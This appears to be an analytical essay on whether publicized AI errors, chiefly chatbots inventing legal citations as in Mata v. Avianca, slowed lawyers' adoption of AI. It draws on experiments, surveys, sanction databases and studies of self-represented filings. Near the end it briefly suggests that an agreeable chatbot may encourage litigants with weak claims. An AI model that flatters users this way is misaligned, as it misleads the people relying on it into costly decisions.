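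Human oversight also removed the effect. When participants read that the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, their average rating fell from 5.39 to 4.30, slightly below the 4.60 for a person working alone. This result is weaker evidence about how people see AI, because a system with a human checker may actually make fewer mistakes. People who reported more discomfort with technology generalized more from an algorithm's failure.

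All these studies compared responses to a story about an AI failure with responses to a story about a human failure. They had no group that read neither story, so they do not show how much the AI story changed people's beliefs. Participants also imagined being judged by an AI system, and few could have chosen a different one. In three of the studies, they said they would be less willing to apply for a public service after an algorithm's failure than after a person's, by 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations.

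These results have mixed implications for professionals. Lawyers who think all AI is alike have little reason to replace a discredited chatbot with a rival, so fewer should switch tools and more should stop using AI. But sellers of specialist legal tools constantly tell lawyers that their products differ from public chatbots, and that message removed the effect in the experiment. Lawyers who review AI drafts also provide the human oversight themselves. Their clients, who may know only that AI was involved, seem more likely to generalize from one failure to all AI.

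### Which kinds of bad news change plans

An experiment on managers gives some idea of how bad news about AI affects people who already use it at work. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues randomly assigned 1,995 American and British managers to one of three videos, each about two minutes long (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Melbourne Institute working paper, 2026). One summarized evidence that AI displaces workers, another evidence that it raises productivity, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

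Managers who saw the video on job displacement scored 0.40 standard deviations lower than the neutral group on an index of their plans to adopt AI, and 0.44 lower on willingness to argue for it at work. About two-thirds of them fell below that group's average on these measures. They also planned to hire less. The productivity video had no significant average effect, though it made managers whose teams seldom used AI more willing to argue for it.

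This experiment is relevant because a two-minute video changed the plans of managers who were mostly enthusiastic about AI, although nobody in it saw news of an AI error. About three-quarters of the managers said their teams used AI at least weekly, and over 70% felt positive about it. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the productivity video failed because managers already knew about the benefits, and that a manager's own experience will probably override general information. Yet the displacement video affected managers with and without much AI experience to a similar degree.

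One explanation is that managers who use AI every day learn how well it works but learn little about how many jobs it will eliminate. News of an error is about how well AI works, so experience should weaken their reaction to it more than it weakened their reaction to the news about jobs. The effect of 0.4 standard deviations is therefore a poor estimate of how the same managers would react to a story about invented citations. I would guess the effect would be smaller, because most of them already know that AI makes things up.

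*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) supports the last point. The researchers gave 960 Americans scenarios based on reported incidents, such as a chatbot citing a nonexistent law in a dispute over a fence. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, including hallucinations, but often unaware of failures that began earlier, such as developers collecting or using data improperly. A scandal about where clients' confidential documents ended up might therefore change more minds than another false citation.

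Opinion can also turn against AI without any single failure. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss residents in early 2022 and 1,488 in mid-2023. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision, from detecting fake news to releasing prisoners. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from about 24% to 30%, and the share saying only a human should decide rose from 18% to 26%.

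ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, along with a great deal of good and bad news about AI. Without an unaffected group for comparison, the surveys can't show whether reports of errors caused the change. They also don't show that people avoided AI. By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, and a person can object to AI deciding who gets a loan while using it to write emails.

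The survey shows a change in who objects. Acceptance stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees and fell among those with less education, so the gap between them widened. In contrast, more educated parents were the first to withdraw from vaccination during the MMR scare. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the best-informed group will always react most strongly to bad news about a technology.

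### From the laboratory to the office

None of these studies recorded whether professionals used AI less after reading about an error. An estimate based on the experiments would have to account for several differences between participants and practicing lawyers, some of which would raise the estimate and others lower it.

The experiments probably exaggerate how readily people give up a useful tool, because using the tool saved participants no work. In both sets of experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who chose the model still entered their own forecasts, so rejecting it took no extra time. A lawyer who stops using AI for research may have to spend an afternoon on work that used to take ten minutes. The extra work recurs every working day, even as people forget the news story.

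But the stakes in the experiments were trivial. A participant who trusted the wrong forecast lost a few dollars, whereas a lawyer can lose a client or a license. Yu, Chen and colleagues interviewed professionals for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* and found that they weighed these consequences when deciding whether to use AI. One said that the client holds the lawyer solely responsible for any mistake, even when the AI vendor has promised to cover the firm's losses.

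Reading about an AI error that affected someone else also differs from experiencing one. Participants in the 2015 study watched the model miss repeatedly, while a newspaper reader learns of a single failure and nothing about the thousands of uses that went well. How much the report changes a reader's opinion should depend on how much they already know about the tool. As an invented example, suppose people judge a tool by its record and count the reported failure as one more error. Someone who had found one error in ten uses would raise their estimate of the error rate from 10% to 18%, while someone who had found 50 errors in 500 uses would raise it from 10% to 10.2%.

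This is a simplification, but it fits the MMR scare, when mothers with earlier experience of the vaccine were less likely to refuse it. It also fits research cited in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, which found that people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms and lose trust quickly once they see errors. Regular users lost that expectation long ago and kept using AI. A scandal should therefore deter people who have not started using AI more than existing users, and researchers who survey only current users would miss most of the effect.

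Experienced users can still learn something from a scandal. A lawyer who already knows how often AI invents cases may not know that citing one can lead to suspension. Reading about a suspended lawyer gives them a stronger reason to check more citations than to stop using the tool.

In interviews by Yu, Chen and colleagues, one participant said it is now "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. That person was one of only two interviewed about law and was mainly an expert in research, so the remark cannot show how common the feeling is. Participants in all four fields also said they became more positive about AI as they used it, especially where their organization supported it.

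One participant, who worked in public health, asked an AI model to explain vaccines to Black Americans, and it used a bulletproof vest as an analogy. The participant called this "hugely problematic" but repeated the experiment later and found that the model no longer made the mistake. Someone who had only read about the first answer would have had no reason to repeat the experiment.

The sample limits how far these accounts generalize. Everyone interviewed had worked directly with AI tools or closely with professionals who used them, so people who had been put off entirely were unlikely to take part.

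People also may not do what they say they will. Merritt and colleagues measured managers' plans just after the video, and Longoni and colleagues asked people to imagine needing a benefit, but neither study followed up. Even the travelers who changed their bookings to avoid the DC-10 had mostly returned within two months. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports that studies of AI advice conflict partly because some ask bystanders to judge the advice and others ask people to decide whether to follow it. Most people who read a news story about AI are bystanders at the time and decide whether to use the tool later, when they have work to do.

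A large law firm could run the missing experiment at little cost. It could send a report of a court sanction to a randomly chosen half of its offices and compare how often lawyers in each half used the firm's AI tools over the next three months. The firm would need to choose a case that had not made national news, and its logs would not include chatbot use on personal phones. But the experiment would measure use instead of intentions, and three months would be long enough to see whether any drop lasted.

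## Reading the adoption figures for lawyers since 2023

Without such an experiment, the only evidence of how lawyers responded to publicized AI failures is surveys and a list of court decisions. Both begin around the time of the profession's best-known AI failure.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two attorneys used ChatGPT to research their opposition to an airline's motion to dismiss a personal injury claim. They later said they did so because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six nonexistent decisions, with invented quotations. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the attorneys stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

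On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the attorneys had acted in bad faith. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* summarizes the ruling as punishing the attorneys for doubling down as well as for the original error. The case would lower adoption only if lawyers who read about it concluded that ChatGPT was unsafe for research. They could instead conclude just that someone has to look up the citations.

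### What four surveys measured

Four regular surveys track lawyers' use of AI, and use rose in all of them. LexisNexis surveys legal professionals in the UK. 8am (2026), which sells software for running law firms, surveys people who work mostly in North America. The legal news service Law360, which LexisNexis owns, reported its results in *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026). Raconteur (2025) gives figures from Thomson Reuters, the owner of the Westlaw research service.

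| Survey | Respondents | What counts as use | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | 543 UK legal professionals, mid-2026 | Any use of AI for legal work | 61% (August 2025) to 94% |
| 8am | More than 1,300 legal professionals, September–October 2025 | A person's use of general-purpose AI tools for work | 31% (previous report) to 69% |
| Law360 | 395 law firm attorneys, November 2025–January 2026 | Use three or more times a week | 27% (previous survey) to 47% |
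| Thomson Reuters | Legal professionals, 2025 report | The firm uses generative AI across the organization | 14% (2024) to 26% |

The levels in the last column can't be compared because the surveys measure different things. LexisNexis and 8am would count a lawyer who asks ChatGPT one work question a month as a user, but Law360's measure of frequent use would exclude her. Thomson Reuters would not count her firm if it had never introduced AI for everyone. Even figures from the same company can measure different things. Thomson Reuters' next report found that 55% of firms used general-purpose AI tools, according to The Daily Record (2026), but that does not mean firm-wide use had doubled from 26%.

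A trend within one survey series is more useful, as long as the question and the kind of respondent stay the same. But these surveys question different people each time, so the mix can shift. In the mid-2026 LexisNexis survey, 89% of in-house lawyers used AI weekly, compared with 52% of barristers, who specialize in arguing in court. If in-house lawyers' share of the next survey rose by 10 percentage points and barristers' share fell by 10, the weekly-use figure would rise by almost four points without anyone changing their habits.

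Report dates can also be misleading. 8am's 69% comes from its 2026 report, but the company collected the answers between September 19 and October 18, 2025, according to LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). The figure was 27% two reports earlier, and use apparently rose by four points in one year and 38 in the next. Such a sudden jump may partly reflect a change in who answered the survey.

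### Matching use with worry

LexisNexis is the only one of the four with a long record of both use and worry about false information. Legal Futures' *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (2026) reported that use had grown from 61% to 94% in a year and worry from 57% to 83%. But the 57% dates from January 2024, more than a year and a half before the 61%. The table below pairs use and worry figures by date.

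| Survey period | Respondents | Use | Worry about false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | 1,175 | 11%, at least monthly | |
| January 2024 | 1,225 | 26%, at least monthly | 57% called hallucinations a hurdle to adoption |
| August–September 2024 | 803, including Ireland | 41%, for work | 76% were concerned about public AI tools |
| August 2025 | More than 700 | 61%, for work | 77% were concerned about inaccurate output |
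| Mid-2026 | 543 | 94%, at any frequency | 83% worried about lawyers relying on it |

When the figures are matched by date, most of the increase in worry came during 2024. Between LexisNexis' *Fast law* (2024) and the mid-2026 survey, use more than doubled but worry rose by only seven points. *The AI Culture Clash* (Brown, 2025) reports the 77% that should be compared with the 61%.

The large increase during 2024 may partly result from differences in wording. In LexisNexis' *Lawyers cross into the new era of generative AI* (2024), the 57% named hallucinations among the biggest hurdles to adoption. A lawyer who checks every citation might worry about hallucinations without seeing them as a hurdle. The 2026 figure, from LexisNexis' *Lawyer preference for AI grounded in legal sources rises to 81%* (2026), covers worry about "lawyers relying on inaccurate or fabricated information," so it may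 include careful lawyers who worry about their colleagues. The 26-point rise therefore probably overstates how much more anxious lawyers have become.

The measure of use changed too. In 2025, LexisNexis divided lawyers into those who used generative AI, those who planned to and those with no plans, whereas the 2026 results describe how often people use AI. Someone who had tried it twice might have chosen "planning to" in 2025 but counted as a user in 2026. In August 2025, 6% had no plans to use it, according to LexisNexis' *Two-thirds of UK Lawyers Now Use AI, Yet Firm Culture Slows Progress* (2025), and in 2026, 6% did not use AI at all. Almost everyone who had planned to use AI seems to have started, or at least to be counted as a user now.

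Some of the rise is real. In the 2025 survey, 11% of lawyers used generative AI heavily for day-to-day work, according to Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis report*. A year later, 34% used AI daily.

Law360 found that lawyers' enthusiasm for AI fell as their use of it rose. Among law firm attorneys who used AI three or more times a week, the share who felt positive about it fell from 73% to 51% in a year. Among less frequent users, it fell from 38% to 16%. Most of those who were no longer positive had apparently become neutral. Wrong answers were firm lawyers' top concern, but Joe Green, the chief innovation officer at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, suggested that enthusiasm fell because lawyers were trying harder tasks and running into the technology's limits, a cause unrelated to scandals.

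A change in who is in each group could also produce this pattern. If the keenest occasional users become frequent users, but are less enthusiastic than the existing frequent users, both groups' averages fall even if nobody has changed their mind. The share of all firm attorneys who were both frequent users and positive about AI rose from about 20% to 24%.

### Counting the errors

Charlotin's database is the main record of AI errors in court. Each entry is a decision that discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on material an AI system invented. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions. Some entries record a fine or suspension and others only a warning.

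Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and counted the American entries that involved a lawyer:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to early October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. entries involving a lawyer | 4 | 14 | 207 | 361 |

The early figures agree with Charlotin's database, which lists four such decisions in 2023, including *Mata*, and ten from January through October 2024, consistent with 14 for the full year. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the split in the database at about 60% self-represented litigants and 40% attorneys.

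These totals are not error rates, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepare with AI. The number of entries depends on four things:

recorded errors = lawyers who use AI × AI-assisted filings per lawyer × share of those filings with invented material × share of the errors that a court catches and the database records

Surveys measure only how many lawyers use AI. Between 2024 and 2025, entries rose about 15-fold, while the fastest-growing survey measure of use, 8am's, rose 2.2-fold. Even if all of that 2.2-fold increase happened in the same period, the other three factors together must have grown almost sevenfold. Lawyers may have become more careless, used AI in more of their filings, or been caught more often.

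Much of the increase in recorded errors probably comes from lawyers being caught more often. After *Mata*, judges and opposing lawyers knew what to look for. The press coverage that Charlotin lists begins in May 2025, and he invites readers to send him cases, so his record is probably more complete for 2025 than for 2023. A publicized failure can therefore increase the number of recorded errors even while it makes lawyers more careful.

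Growth in recorded errors has since slowed. In 2026, entries have accumulated at a little over twice the daily rate of 2025, while frequent use rose about 1.7-fold between Law360's last two surveys. The periods don't line up exactly, but recorded errors now seem to be growing only somewhat faster than use.

These American errors should be compared with surveys by 8am or Law360, not with the British survey. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* (2026).

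### Whether the failures slowed the rise

None of the four surveys shows lawyers as a group giving up AI. The simplest reading is that the failures had no effect on total use, but they might have slowed its growth. The LexisNexis figures show how much the answer depends on the baseline.

Use was 11% in the first survey and 26% in the second. A straight line through those figures rises by about two percentage points a month. But new technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The simplest S-curve assumes that the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant percentage, here about 15% a month. The next table uses the straight line and this S-curve as baselines, both projected from the first two surveys.

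| Survey | Reported use | Expected on a straight line | Expected on an S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 41% | 42% | 51% |
| January 2025 | 46% | 51% | 66% |
| August 2025 | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| Mid-2026 | 94% | 86% | 96% |

An analyst who compared use with the straight line would see little sign of a slowdown, but one who compared it with the S-curve would conclude that use was 23 points below the curve by August 2025, about nine months behind, and had almost caught up a year later.

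Neither baseline is very reliable, because each rests on two surveys and LexisNexis later changed what counted as use. The first survey, described in LexisNexis' *Generative AI and the future of the legal profession* (2023), ended on June 6, 2023, after newspapers had begun reporting the invented cases but before the judge ruled in *Mata*. Both baselines therefore include any early effect of the coverage.

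Some other evidence suggests a slowdown in late 2023. The share of in-house lawyers who expected their outside law firms to use generative AI fell from 70% in mid-2023 to 57% in January 2024. Mark Smith of LexisNexis suspected the main reason was accuracy and "fear of having the wrong advice." By September 2024 the share was back to 71%. A brief scare would produce this pattern, but some of the fall may be due to wording, because the 2023 survey asked whether firms should use "cutting-edge technology, including generative AI tools," which is easier to agree with.

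Some lawyers did delay adopting AI. Samuel Pitchford, a council solicitor in Wales, told LexisNexis in early 2024 that his team was avoiding generative AI for research because of hallucinations. He expected to use it once his team could subscribe to tools trained only on legal sources. *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It* (Heidrick, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents in the latest 8am survey cited lack of trust in the results as a significant barrier to adoption, fewer than cited data security (46%) or ethical issues (42%). Distrust can also come from a lawyer's own experience with the tools, so that 39% can't all be attributed to publicity.

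Law firms would probably have adopted AI slowly even if no lawyer had ever cited a case invented by AI. Zachary Warren of Thomson Reuters told Raconteur that the jump in firm-wide use came when it did because adoption takes time, especially at firms that avoid risk. Raconteur describes 2023 as a year of learning about the technology and 2024 as a year of small trials, a sequence that would have kept use low in 2024.

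The evidence fits a modest delay in adoption in 2023 and 2024 better than a lasting effect, though there may have been no delay at all. The share of Thomson Reuters' respondents who felt hesitant about generative AI fell from 35% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. The number of recorded court errors then rose steeply, yet use kept growing in later surveys.

### Whether lawyers moved to legal-specific tools

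The failures may also have changed which tools lawyers use. Raconteur credits AI platforms built for legal work with easing the fears that followed *Mata*. In LexisNexis's August 2025 survey, 51% of the lawyers who used AI had a tool built for legal work, and the other 49% used only general ones such as ChatGPT. A January 2026 survey of 848 UK legal professionals found that lawyers preferred specialist tools for research and formal drafting, where mistakes are more serious, and used general tools more for low-risk internal work (LexisNexis, *AI and the redesign of legal work*, 2026).

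That division of labor is what one would expect if lawyers had learned from *Mata*, but it does not show that they had abandoned general chatbots. Many seem to have added a legal tool and kept the chatbot. In 8am's survey, 42% used legal-specific tools and 69% used general-purpose ones, and both shares had more than doubled in a year, according to ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training*. If the scandals had driven lawyers from general chatbots to legal tools, use of the chatbots should have fallen or at least grown more slowly.

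LexisNexis's figures on lawyers' comfort with legally grounded AI are weaker evidence of a shift toward it than they first appear. The share who were comfortable was 65% in January 2024, then 72%, 70% and 72% in three later surveys, and 81% in mid-2026. It hardly changed between September 2024 and January 2026, while recorded court errors multiplied. The 2024 surveys also asked about a tool with "hallucination-free, linked citations," and a lawyer could feel confident about such a tool while doubting that anyone sells one.

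Legal tools do make errors that reach court. Charlotin records that the lawyer blamed for an invented case in *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a California case from May 2025, had used Lexis+ AI. Counsel pointed out to the court that LexisNexis had advertised the product's citations as hallucination-free. Charlotin also lists Westlaw's CoCounsel as the source of two false quotations and an invented scholarly work in *United States v. Farris*, a case from April 2026.

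Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 117 name a tool. Vaquill counted about 57 that mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and 30 to 40 that mention a product sold to lawyers, so a lawyer who switches to a legal tool still has to check its citations. We can't tell from these counts which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with each.

Some of the lawyers who adopted legal AI tools would have done so without any scandal, because the tools offer access to case law and stronger protection for confidential documents, and vendors market them heavily. The best evidence that scandals increased adoption of these tools would be a rise in new subscriptions above the earlier trend just after a widely reported error, which vendors could check in their records.

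### The risk of not using AI

Court sanctions gave lawyers a reason to avoid AI, but clients and career concerns pushed them toward it. In Thomson Reuters' 2025 survey, 59% of corporate legal departments wanted their outside law firms to use generative AI, and 13% were opposed. By mid-2026, 46% of the lawyers LexisNexis surveyed believed their careers would suffer if their organization failed to embrace AI fully, up from 28% a year earlier.

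Refusing to use AI may also become a legal risk. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. The taskforce concluded that not using AI can amount to negligence if a reasonable person of similar seniority in the same field would have used it. According to the law firm Steptoe, the statement gives the example of a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider AI-assisted review of a large set of documents.

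The statement is not a court ruling and covers only England and Wales. In the United States, 40 states require lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, which is a weaker duty because a lawyer can understand a tool and decide not to use it. Steptoe suggests the American duty may develop in the same direction as the British one.

The taskforce's statement came too late to explain the rise in use from 2023 to 2025, though pressure from clients may explain some of it. The statement matters for how lawyers respond to future failures, because the test for negligence depends on what comparable professionals do. The more lawyers use AI for a task, the harder it becomes to defend not using it. In mid-2023, a lawyer who gave up ChatGPT after reading about *Mata* was joining the great majority of lawyers, who didn't use it. A British lawyer who gives up AI for document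 review today would have to explain to a client, and perhaps to a court, why she did by hand what most of her peers do with AI. She could avoid that risk by continuing to use AI and checking its output more carefully.

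## Checking who the users are in court cases

Lawyers as a group kept taking up AI after the scandals, but the total can rise even if careful lawyers give AI up, as long as enough less careful people start using it. Court decisions usually identify who filed each invented citation, and most of the people caught are lawyers in small practices or litigants without a lawyer. This doesn't show that the scandals changed who uses AI, because these cases leave out everyone who used it well.

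### Lawyers caught, by size of practice

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), looked up where the American lawyers in Charlotin's database worked. She downloaded the entries on October 9, 2025, and kept 114 cases in which a court or an opponent had found or suspected AI errors in a lawyer's filing. Some cases involved more than one firm, so she counted 129 firms and government offices. She took their sizes from websites and directories, and sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone.

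| Size of practice | Number caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| 101–1,000 lawyers | 5 | 4% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 2% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

Five lawyers, all in solo or small practices, appeared in more than one case, and one appeared in four within 30 days. Counting each of the five only once barely changes the 90% share of solo and small practices.

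About half of American lawyers in private practice work alone, so the 50% for solo practices is less striking than it may seem. The national figures in Carson and Park's *The Lawyer Statistical Report* are for 2005. Newer ones are hard to find. The American Bar Association's 2019 profile of the profession had no breakdown by firm size, as Above the Law noted in *New ABA Report* (2019). The State Bar of California's *Where Do California Attorneys Work?* (2019) has more recent figures, but only for California. The next table leaves out government offices and uses size bands that all three sources share.

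| Size of practice | Practices caught, U.S., 2023–2025 | Lawyers in private practice, U.S., 2005 | Lawyers in private practice, California, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 51% | 49% | 36% |
| 2–100 lawyers | 43% | 35% | 44% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 6% | 16% | 20% |

Large firms appear in the cases about a third as often as you would expect from the number of lawyers they employ. Solo lawyers' share matches the old national figure but is well above California's, so whether they are overrepresented depends on the comparison. The 2005 figures probably understate large firms' share of lawyers today, because firms with more than 100 lawyers grew from employing 7% of all law firm lawyers in 1980 to 33% in 2005.

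Lawyers are a better basis for this comparison than firms, because a firm with 1,000 lawyers has far more chances to file a bad citation than a firm with one. Comparing firms would lead to the opposite conclusion. In 2005, 99% of private practices had 20 lawyers or fewer, so small practices would seem slightly under-represented among those caught. A count of lawyers who litigate would be better still, since many lawyers at large firms never file anything in court, but neither source provides one.

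The gap between solo lawyers and those in large firms widens after adjusting for how many in each group use AI. LawSites' *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025) describes an American Bar Association survey of 512 lawyers in private practice, in which 18% of solo lawyers and 46% of those in firms of 100 or more reported using AI in 2024. Using the 2005 figures, solo lawyers were about three times as likely to be caught as lawyers in large firms per person, and about eight times as likely per AI user.

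The true figure for 2025 was probably closer to three than eight, because small practices have been catching up. In a 2026 survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms, 71% of solo lawyers, 75% of small firms and 86% of mid-sized firms had adopted AI (North Carolina Bar Association, *By The Numbers*, 2026). Both estimates rest on only seven cases at large firms, so a few more cases would change them considerably.

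### Why small practices might be caught more often

Carelessness is only one possible reason, since lawyers in small practices may also do more of the work in which errors come to light. An opponent has a motive to check a court filing, but an error in a contract or a memo may never reach a judge. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 64 of the 114 cases involved the plaintiff's lawyer and 35 the defendant's. Based on Vaquill's counts, contract, injury, civil rights and employment disputes made up about 65% of the lawyer entries with a recorded area of law by October 2026. A solo lawyer who sues a company in such a dispute often faces a larger firm with the staff to look up every case.

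Small practices have fewer people to catch a mistake before filing. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff. Small practices are also less likely to have an AI policy. In the Clio survey, 57% of solo lawyers and 55% of small firms had none, while more than 75% of firms with over 200 employees had one, according to Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*.

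The choice of tool may matter too. Among firms that were using or considering AI in the Bar Association's 2024 survey, 62% of solo lawyers and 64% of firms with two to nine lawyers named ChatGPT, compared with 36% of firms with 100 or more. In an earlier survey reported by Akron Legal News, 39% of larger firms had AI built for legal work, compared with roughly 20% of smaller firms. In Pfefferkorn's sample, ChatGPT appears in 18 of the 34 cases that identify a tool.

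More staff and better tools have not protected every large organization. Pfefferkorn's list includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers. In March 2026, a federal prosecutor in North Carolina said he was resigning over invented quotations in a brief produced with AI (Strom, 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*).

### Whether large firms pulled back

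Pfefferkorn's analysis covers a single period, so it can't show whether the mix of lawyers who use AI changed after *Mata*. The Bar Association's surveys give a rough indication, because they report AI use by firm size for three years in a row.

| Size of firm | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| 10–49 lawyers | 11% | 11% | 30% |
| 100 or more lawyers | 23% | 16% | 46% |

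From 2022 to 2023, reported use fell by seven percentage points in the largest firms and rose by ten among solo lawyers, as one would expect if a scandal had frightened cautious firms but not others. I wouldn't put much weight on this pattern, because the survey never defined "artificial intelligence" and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so many of the 2022 answers probably refer to older software. A seven-point change in one size group could also be chance if the earlier surveys were about as small as the 2024 one.

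By 2024, reported AI use in the largest firms had almost tripled, and their lead over solo lawyers had grown. If these firms did cut back on AI after *Mata*, they did so only briefly.

### The rise in people suing without a lawyer

Pfefferkorn set aside another 160 cases that involved self-represented litigants, who have no lawyer. Two studies of federal civil courts, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) and *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), suggest that AI is bringing more of these litigants to court. Both studies leave out cases brought by prisoners.

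| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Court records | More than 4.5 million cases, fiscal years 2005–2026 | About 2.8 million cases, fiscal years 2008–2025 |
| Self-represented share | About 11% until 2022, 16.8% in 2025 | 11.3% before ChatGPT's release, 16.9% after |
| Complaints tested for AI text | 1,600, by lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs | 12,842, by self-represented plaintiffs only |
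| Method of detection | Pangram, a commercial detector | Three features of writing style |
| Result | 0.1% in 2019–2022, 18% in early 2026 | A net 13.9% of later complaints not written on court forms |

Both studies draw on the same federal court database, so the near-identical rises they report are not independent evidence. Self-represented litigants were involved in about 23,000 new cases a year from 2005 to 2022, and 41,490 in fiscal 2025.

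Shah and Levy found that nearly all the additional cases came from plaintiffs, who choose to be in court, rather than defendants, who do not. The increase was concentrated in areas where people had often represented themselves before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was almost absent in areas such as patents. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual figure from before AI.

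Shah and Levy looked for AI directly by running 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year through the detector. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, which suggests that false alarms are rare. The flagged share was 1% in 2023, then rose to 3.5%, 10.5% and 18% in the following years. These percentages include complaints written by lawyers, so they don't measure how many self-represented plaintiffs used AI.

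Cohen-Sasson examined only self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights cases and a broad group of other federal statutory cases. AI-written prose tends to have sentences of more even length, have a more varied vocabulary and use certain words more often. He ranked each complaint on these three features and flagged those with a high combined score. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so he subtracted the share of pre-ChatGPT complaints that were flagged to get the net 13.9%. Among complaints written on standard court forms, which leave less room for prose, the net figure was 4.3%. The 13.9% rose to 15.4% with a looser cutoff and fell to 10.3% with a stricter one.

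Visible AI drafting accounts for only part of the surge. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 55% more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before it, so about 35% of the later filings were additional. But the net flagged share was 9.8% for form and non-form complaints combined. Many people may have asked a chatbot for advice and then written the complaint themselves, which neither method would detect, or something other than AI may have led them to file.

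Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues for other causes. One is growing household debt, since people who fall behind get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But that would produce more self-represented defendants, and their number fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Another is that federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025, leaving people to bring their own cases. This could explain some of the increase in 2025, but the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% by 2024.

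AI therefore seems to be a substantial cause, though neither study can show how many cases people would have filed without it. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has been able to answer that question (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

### Who the new litigants are

Among the later non-form complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study, 79% of those flagged for AI came from plaintiffs new to his sample, compared with 70% of the rest. This suggests AI is drawing in newcomers as well as helping habitual litigants file more. The newcomers are not especially poor, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fees were waived fell from 42% to 36% as filings surged.

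Nan Zhong, an engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before suing four universities that had rejected his son. None took the case, so he drafted the complaints with AI, according to Law360 Pulse. Other litigants followed online guides that recommended drafting a petition with Microsoft Copilot and filing it in Vermont, where the federal court had a reputation for speed. Self-represented filings in that district rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024, nearly all of them from immigrants seeking decisions on long-delayed applications (The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution...*).

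The judge ruled in *Mata* in June 2023, and the self-represented share of filings started to climb in the fiscal year that began that October. Reports that ChatGPT invented cases clearly did not keep self-represented litigants from using it, perhaps because many had never seen the reports. These litigants also have less to lose than lawyers, who can be suspended. By March 2026, US courts had imposed monetary sanctions on at least 24 self-represented litigants for misusing AI, according to Strom.

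People who sue without a lawyer may also learn less as a group from their mistakes, because so many are newcomers. A lawyer fined for invented citations will file again and can check the next brief, but most people who represent themselves may sue only once, and those who sue later have to learn about the problem from scratch.

### How their cases ended

AI has not visibly helped self-represented litigants win. Shah and Levy looked at cases that ended within 180 days and found a similar mix of outcomes before and after AI. Judges dismissed about 60% of cases before and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law treats the changes in losses and settlements as a possible improvement. If dismissals count as losses, total losses fell only from about 79% to 76%.

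Cohen-Sasson compared flagged and unflagged complaints from the same period. Judges dismissed 61% of the flagged complaints and 54% of the unflagged ones, even though the flagged ones contained more legal citations. Among cases with a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged ones (6.4%) and 8.4% of the unflagged ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results do not show that AI weakened anyone's case. Cheap drafting may lead more people with weak claims to file, and a chatbot that agrees with them may encourage them. The outcomes also cover only closed cases, and many recent cases are still open.

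### Whether the mix of users changed

Self-represented litigants' share of those caught hardly changed, though one might expect it to have grown if careless newcomers had replaced careful lawyers.

| American entries | Self-represented | Lawyers | Self-represented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | 160 | 114 | 58% |
| Up to October 2026 (Vaquill) | 885 | 587 | 60% |
| Added between the two counts | 725 | 473 | 61% |

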